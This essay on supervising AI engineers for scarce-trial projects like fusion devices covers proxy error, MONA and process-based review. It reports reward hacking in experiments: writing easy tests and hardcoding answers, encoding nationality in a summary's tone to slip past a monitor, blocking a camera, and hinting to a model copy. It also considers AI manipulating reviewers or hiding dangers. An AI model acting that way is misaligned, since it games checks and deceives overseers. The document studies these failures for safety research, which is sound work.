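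One way to estimate σ is to train an ensemble of surrogates with different starting values or data and measure how much their predictions disagree. Averaging the predictions also cancels some of the errors. In the example with normal errors, averaging four surrogates with independent errors would raise the true quality of the design predicted to be best out of a million from 3.4 to 4.3. If half of the error variance were common to all four, the true quality would rise only to 3.8, and adding more surrogates with the same shared error could not raise it above 4.0.

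The weakness of this method is that an ensemble's members can share errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles greatly reduced over-optimisation in language models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles didn't eliminate it, because the members often made the same mistakes. Ten surrogates trained on one plasma simulator will give similar predictions even where the simulator's physics is wrong, and their low disagreement would then make a bad design look safe.

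A programme can also keep several high-scoring designs instead of only the top one. *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a chip-placement policy to find several different layouts with competitive wirelength. The policy earns a bonus for novelty only when the wirelength is close to the best found so far, since otherwise it could collect the bonus with strange, useless layouts. The choice between the candidates can then be made later in the design process. So far the team has checked them mainly with a quick congestion estimate, which is another proxy.

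*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for learning the reward from human experts' layouts, because experts consider factors that wirelength leaves out, such as power delivery. This approach might have helped with BlackParrot, where the expert's layout had the best timing but the worst proxy cost. However, the approach needs a supply of expert designs, and a reward learned from human judgement is also a proxy with its own weaknesses.

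### Spending real trials on the best scores

Real trials can show which designs are as good as their scores suggest. Among the million designs with normally distributed errors, if engineers build the four with the highest scores and keep the best, its true quality will be about 4.0 on average, compared with 3.4 for the top scorer alone.

With heavy-tailed errors, the same plan wastes money. The top four designs score so high because of enormous errors, so the best of them is worth only about 1.1, and four designs picked at random would do almost as well. Four designs with scores of about 3 would be a much better choice, because the best of those is worth about 2.4. If the first device fails badly after an extremely high score, the engineers should probably distrust the other extremely high scores too, instead of working down the list.

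A design that falls short of its score doesn't by itself show that the proxy is bad. When a proxy has normally distributed errors, the best of 1,000 designs can fall short of its score by half, and the proxy can still be well worth having. A fairer test is to build two designs, one with the top score and one with an average score. With that proxy, the top scorer would lose only about 1% of the time, compared with half the time for a useless proxy. A single loss is therefore strong evidence against the proxy, and a useless proxy would have at least one loss in two such pairs three times out of four. Showing that a proxy is good takes longer, because a useless one would still win five times in a row one time in 32.

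Two pairs would use up all four fusion devices, two of them on designs that nobody expected to be good. No programme would do that with complete machines, but one could do it with magnet joints, pumps, or shots on an existing tokamak.

Correcting a proxy usually takes more trials than discovering that it is wrong. Two or three may be enough to correct a constant error, but the correction to NIF's simulator needed about 15 to 20 shots. Replacing a proxy altogether takes far more. Chen and Han trained their surrogate on 5,000 layouts, which took 63 hours to produce with 16 running at once. The effort was worthwhile, because their best method cut the worst timing violation by 22% and total violations by 51% on five circuits kept out of training.

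However, the repair may not work on a new problem. On those five circuits, three of which had close relatives in the training data, the surrogate put about 79% of pairs of layouts in the right order. When Chen and Han trained it on nine circuits and tested it on a tenth, it ordered only 54% to 64% of pairs correctly, depending on the circuit. A chip designer can fix that by generating another 500 layouts for the new circuit, which takes about six hours. But a company with a surrogate trained on one kind of fusion machine would have to build the next kind to measure the surrogate's error on it.

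## Judging the engineering work instead of the test result

A programme that can't build enough machines to correct its proxies could pay experienced engineers to judge the AI's work as it goes along. A reviewer can score a proposed magnet joint in an afternoon, years before a finished device shows whether the joint was a good idea.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, argue for supervising the process because it works for long tasks where outcomes aren't available, and because an AI trained without an outcome measure has none to game. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer's opinion is also a measure and so is subject to Goodhart's law.

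The first argument is strong for a programme with only four devices. In the example of a device with 1,000 good-or-bad decisions, a design based on exact scores from four devices would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. If a reviewer was right about 60% of the decisions, a design based on the reviewer's opinions would be 6.3 standard deviations above average. Reviewers don't need to be very good to beat four device tests, as long as they are still right 60% of the time once the AI has learned what they like.

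### One step in designing a cheaper lidar

Ought wants to break work into small tasks that people can understand and check. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has described a different version, which he credits mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It lets the AI think in ways nobody can follow but restricts what it can learn from. Byrnes explains this version in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* with the example of a project to make a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances.

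Suppose the AI works for five hours in a sealed computer environment, with a saved copy of the internet but no way to contact anyone. It then proposes buying two samples of a cheaper laser and measuring how far their wavelength drifts between −40°C and 85°C. Before anyone orders the lasers, a reviewer compares this proposal with three alternatives from the same AI, such as redesigning the mirror first. The reviewer gives the laser test 7 out of 10 and the alternatives 4, 5 and 6. The trainer then updates the AI so that it is more likely to think in the way that led to the laser test. This update covers only what the AI did in those five hours, not any earlier step.

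When the lasers arrive, they drift far too much. The AI uses the measurements in its next proposal, but its score of 7 stays the same, and would even if the finished lidar failed on the road a year later. The programme can use test results to guide the project, but never to reward or punish the steps that led to them. To save time, it can review a small share of the steps and let the AI carry out the rest.

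Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose the step with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + reviewer's forecast of the step's later value

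The change matters most when an early step can make later rewards easier to get. For example, an AI might write the acceptance test for a pump and then design a pump to pass it.

| Test the AI writes | Reviewer's score for the test | Pump's score on the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test because its total is higher. MONA trains the first step using only the reviewer's scores, 0.8 for the demanding test and 0.6 for the easy one, so it favours the demanding test. The reviewer only has to think the easy test is a little less useful, and doesn't have to notice that the AI is cheating. Reviewing each step isn't enough by itself, since the ordinary method in this example also uses the reviewer's score.

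Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a policy trained with MONA will do at least as well as an expert, and can do better, if the reviewer correctly forecasts how well the expert would do by taking over after each step. Any improvement over the expert comes from picking the best-rated step each time, including steps the expert wouldn't have thought of. The proof assumes perfect training, and there may be no reviewer who can make that forecast for a fusion device.

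### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The early experiments used mathematics, where people can check a step without knowing much about the rest of the project. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared a model rewarded for right final answers with one trained to imitate worked solutions. They also added a second model to pick the best of 96 attempts at each problem.

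| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for final answers, with a judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated worked solutions, with a judge trained on people's step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained with the two kinds of feedback gave similar final answers, but those trained on worked solutions reasoned much better. In one example, a model rewarded for its answers gave the correct number of face masks a man uses in two days, 12, but its reasoning included the false statement that there are two days in a day.

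Engineers reuse their reasoning, so faulty reasoning behind a right answer can cause failures later. Scoring SpaceX by its launch results would have rewarded its choice of strut 18 times before a strut broke and destroyed a Falcon 9. A reviewer who asked for load tests on a sample of struts might have caught the problem.

Uesato and colleagues also found that judges trained only on final answers learned to recognise good steps. The judges' predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels they had trained on only 77% of the time. The team warned that this may not hold in other fields, where bad steps lead to good results more often than in mathematics. Such results are common in engineering because safety margins can hide a wrong calculation.

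In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, and the team trained a judge on these labels. When the judge picked the best of many solutions, it got 78.2% of a set of competition problems right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. But the team used the judges only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment couldn't show how reliable step scores remain when a model is trained to raise them.

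Labels on that scale would be affordable for a fusion programme. If an engineer costing $100 an hour spent half an hour on each of 800,000 steps, the total would be $40 million, or 2% of the price of a $2 billion device. The work would also occupy 200 engineers for a year, and there may not be that many suitable fusion engineers available. Lightman and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6 by mainly labelling wrong solutions that their current judge rated highly. An engineering programme could do the same with proposals that an automated reviewer rates highly but a simulation contradicts.

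In the experiments on mathematics, Uesato and colleagues also showed their reviewers a correct solution to each problem. Someone reviewing the design of a fusion power plant wouldn't have that advantage, because nobody has a correct design to show them.

### Testing MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in small environments they built to tempt an AI into cheating over several steps. In one, which resembles the pump example, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it hadn't seen.

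In another environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The team made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored almost perfectly, while a monitor found hardly any mention of nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

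The last environment was a simple grid where the AI had to push one box into a hole. It could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing two into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the AI cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, while after MONA training it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

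Those MONA runs used a perfect reviewer, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with a learned one. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran most settings only once and trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so longer training might have improved the results or brought the cheating back. An AI that usually fails at the task also has few chances to cheat. The result is weak evidence about MONA but a reasonable warning about replacing expensive engineers with a cheap automated reviewer.

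MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. The programming model sometimes wrote code that just listed the tests' expected answers, and the team had to penalise long programs to stop it. In fusion engineering, the equivalent would be a convenient assumption deep in a long calculation. Shorter steps make such cheating easier to catch but require more reviews.

### Step scores outside mathematics

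Researchers have since extended step-level rewards to AI agents that write software or use tools. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists several such systems, including one that scores software engineering against written rubrics. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) scores each step based on what happens immediately after it, and cites large-scale evidence that step-level rewards are essential for long tasks.

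However, many of these methods get their step scores from outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that it's often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so researchers estimate this from how the attempt ended. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes scoring a step by replaying the rest of the task from that point, as VinePPO does. A cruder comparison method in *SAGE* (2026) labels the steps in successful attempts as good and those in failed attempts as bad.

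Neither method helps much when outcomes are scarce. If four fusion devices each took 1,000 decisions and only one worked, the labels in *SAGE* would mark 3,000 decisions as bad, including most of the sensible ones. The second method, finishing a project many times from the same point, would mean building many devices. Farquhar and colleagues also found that this method can undo MONA's protection. When they scored the loan summaries by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decisions, the AI learned to pass hints about nationality to the copy.

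Checks on the work itself are more useful here. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores an agent's intermediate products by whether they meet the task's stated conditions and whether recorded evidence supports them. For a magnet, a program could check that a stress calculation uses the steel's measured strength instead of a guess. This check doesn't require a finished machine, but it can't show whether the stress calculation was worth doing.

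A learned judge can only estimate the answer to that kind of question, which makes it easier to fool. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a judge rewards steps that merely look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### What a reviewer may not know

Byrnes accepts that this kind of supervision wouldn't reward an AI for quietly doing dangerous things in the real world, but he doubts that the AI could get much done. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The reviewer hasn't been doing the project, so she would struggle to know whether the answer matters. She would have to recognise this email as the useful one among perhaps a million similar proposals, and Byrnes thinks that could take almost as much work as redoing the project.

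The AI could tell her in the email why it's asking. Suppose two bolts cracked in fatigue tests, and the cracks look like the result of a brittleness that some steels develop when tempered between about 375°C and 575°C. The reviewer can look up the test reports and understand within a few minutes why the AI sent the email. Outside engineers often review projects this way, as Leitner and Hyde did for the Webb telescope.

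But the AI is rewarded for convincing the reviewer, so its explanations could drift from informing her to manipulating her, as Byrnes points out. In the discussion under *MONA*, a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, one suggestion is to have AI systems argue for and against each step in front of a human judge. An opposing AI could say that the cracked bolts came from a different supplier, or that the proposal only repeats an idea from weeks earlier. This makes reviewing faster and catches some false claims, but it won't catch a mistake that both systems learned from the same textbooks.

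According to the same discussion, reviewers can correct many errors at the next step. If an AI booking a restaurant clicks on the menu by mistake, the reviewer can approve going back. An unnecessary email to a bolt supplier is about as harmless, but cutting a vessel section to the wrong size is not. The programme should therefore spend longer reviewing steps that cost more to undo.

Byrnes's objection about gathering information is harder to answer. The lidar AI says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. It may already know the answer and be asking only because reviewers like careful engineers. The reviewer can't tell whether the AI is uncertain, even though she can tell whether she would be.

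Wasting $225 matters little, but the same problem affects expensive tests. Suppose a programme must choose between two magnet joints, and the wrong choice would cost $10 million. If the AI has no idea which is better, a test that settles it is worth $5 million. If the AI is already 95% sure, the test is worth only $500,000. A $1 million test is therefore worth buying only in the first case, and the reviewer can't tell which case she is in.

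One partial remedy is to judge whether the test is needed by the evidence in the project's files rather than by the AI's undocumented knowledge. If the files contain no evidence about the joints, a regulator or a future engineer may need the test anyway. This will lead to some unnecessary tests, but most engineering projects already pay for evidence that their best engineer could do without.

Byrnes's last objection is that reviewers will reject good ideas that nobody can explain. His example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues agree that an AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

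Filan (2025), interviewing MONA co-author David Lindner, was less sure. He noted that Lee and the commentators didn't dismiss the move once they had seen it. Some of AI's other surprising moves made sense to people after they looked about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Lindner added that he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. This would be a cheap and useful experiment, although an engineer assessing a new alloy can't look ahead perfectly, as a Go reviewer can by playing out the moves.

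Rejecting unexplained ideas also has benefits. A design review would probably have rejected Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked less well outside the corner of the chip where he had tested it. Reviewers can approve a small test of a strange-looking but promising idea before they approve the idea itself. They would then lose only the ideas that show no benefit until someone builds the whole machine, which may include some of the best ideas in fusion.

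### Where reviewers get their judgement

Process-based supervision still depends on outcomes. Reviewers know that a certain weld tends to crack because earlier welds cracked, and they trust a stress calculation because it matched earlier tests. Their advice lets the AI learn from decades of past trials, so it can be much more useful than four new trials. But because their judgement is based on past trials, it is weakest for new designs.

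The designers of the F-1 rocket engine had experience with a smaller engine, but it didn't prepare them for the full-size engine's combustion instability. Simulations predicted that NIF's first fusion ignition campaign would succeed, but it ended in September 2012 without ignition, and the laboratory needed ten more years to achieve it. A reviewer in 2010 could have had good reasons to approve every step of that campaign.

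Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals and the programme picks the one with the best review. The chosen proposal will be about 2.0 standard deviations better than average if reviews have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, as they might for pumps, but only about 0.5 better if the correlation is 0.2. The AI would also learn from all 100 reviews, so if they were poor, it would pick up the reviewers' prejudices along with their knowledge.

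Reviewers can judge most parts of a fusion magnet that nobody has built before well, because it obeys laws that engineers have tested on thousands of other magnets. They have much less evidence for judging a plasma that mostly heats itself. A programme should therefore rely on reviewers for the magnets and use its trials to test the plasma.

### Letting rare trials grade the reviewers

Results from four devices could help to show which reviewers to trust, even though they can't train an AI engineer by themselves. In a combined scheme, reviewers would score each of the AI's steps as in MONA. Before each trial, they would also write down how likely they think specific results are, such as the magnet joints staying below a certain resistance or the plasma lasting ten seconds. The programme would then grade those forecasts against the trial's results and give more weight to the better forecasters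 in future.

One trial can grade hundreds of forecasts because it produces so much telemetry, but they don't all count separately. A single cooling failure could make 50 temperature forecasts wrong at once. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 200 forecasts and a correlation of 0.1, that is just under 10. Adding more forecasts of the same kind could never raise it above 10, so four devices would provide the equivalent of about 38.

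A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose a reviewer gives 80% to events that happen 80% of the time. Her average score is 0.16, while a reviewer who knows nothing and always says 50% gets 0.25. The difference reaches two standard errors after about 28 independent forecasts, or three devices, which is enough to identify the reviewer who knows nothing.

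Overconfidence takes much longer to detect. A reviewer who says 95% for the same events scores about 0.18 on average, and it takes about 114 independent forecasts to distinguish him from the first reviewer. At just under 10 forecasts per device, the programme would need 12 devices. It could collect enough forecasts sooner by having the same people predict the results of part tests and shots on existing machines, although a good record with pumps may be weak evidence of good judgement about plasma.

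Trials also provide a check on forecasts only for designs that somebody builds. If reviewers wrongly reject a magnet joint, no device will include it, and their mistake will never appear in their records. The programme could test a few rejected parts each year to look for such mistakes.

### How results leak back into training

The more a programme uses trial results to change the reviews, the closer it gets to ordinary outcome-based training. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for reviewers to score a step. In the safest, reviewers judge whether the step would help them finish the job themselves. At the other end of the range, they wait for the real result and use it as the score, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

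| Use of a trial result | Outcome pressure on the AI |
|---|---|
| The AI and the reviewers read it before the next step | None on earlier steps |
| It grades forecasts, which changes the reviewers' weight on later projects | Some, through the choice of reviewers |
| Trainers use it to retrain an automated reviewer that then scores the same AI | More, and harder for people to notice |
| It changes the scores of the steps that led to it | The same as ordinary outcome-based training |

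Grading reviewers on their forecasts can bring back the problem of the easy test from the pump example. Suppose the AI proposes to measure a magnet's temperature at its coolest point. A good forecaster will give the magnet a high chance of passing and be right. If the programme treats that forecast as approval, it rewards the AI for a bad test. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger with prediction markets, where traders could spot a trick and bet that it will work without telling anyone it's a trick.

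Filan and Lindner agreed that the worst reviewer for this purpose is moderately well informed, able to predict the good result but not how the AI will get it. A reviewer who can't foresee the result has no reason to reward the trick, and one who understands how the trick works will reject it. Training reviewers to forecast better could move some uninformed reviewers into this middle group.

The programme can reduce the danger by keeping forecasts separate from approval. Someone other than the AI should choose the measurements, and reviewers should approve a step only if they can explain why it would help. Trainers should also avoid rewarding an automated reviewer for the project's success. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post warns that a weaker model trained this way would learn to accept whatever a stronger model advised, and so would no longer restrain the stronger model.

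Tests of four devices can't create much of this pressure because they give an AI too few results to learn what pleases a successful forecaster, but thousands of part tests could. The scheme is therefore safest for rare trials, which teach the AI least, and needs the most care for cheap part tests.

### A generator that works

A successful trial can also miss something that nobody thought to measure. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works as intended, and he shares the plans online. But someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, which he would have learned from the model if he had asked.

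Outcome-based training would give this design full marks because the generator delivers its power. A complete sensor record would look just as good, and more trials wouldn't change the score, because the hundredth generator would also work.

Some replies to Wentworth call this a problem of misuse rather than of the AI's goals, and one objects that the physics is unrealistic. A tokamak can't explode like a warhead, since its plasma contains very little fuel and cools within moments if something goes wrong. But if a fusion plant's operators put ordinary uranium around the plasma, the neutrons could turn it into plutonium for weapons. A test of the plant's electrical output wouldn't show whether the design made that easy.

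Process-based supervision gives people a chance to ask about dangers before they build anything. A programme could require a review of possible weapons uses, just as engineers already review what happens if a valve sticks. Wentworth would reply that people can list only the dangers they know about, and that a powerful AI is most useful on problems whose dangers they don't know. He compares relying on every user to ask the right question with selling a table saw that has no automatic stop. He would rather have the designers build the safeguard in once.

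MONA could make the omission more likely. If reviewers give a lower score to a generator that could help someone make a weapon, an AI trained on their scores has a reason not to mention that danger. Reviewers could reward the AI for reporting dangers, or reward a second AI only for finding them, but they would then have to check many false reports. They would also have to finish checking before anyone published the plans, because published plans can't be withdrawn.
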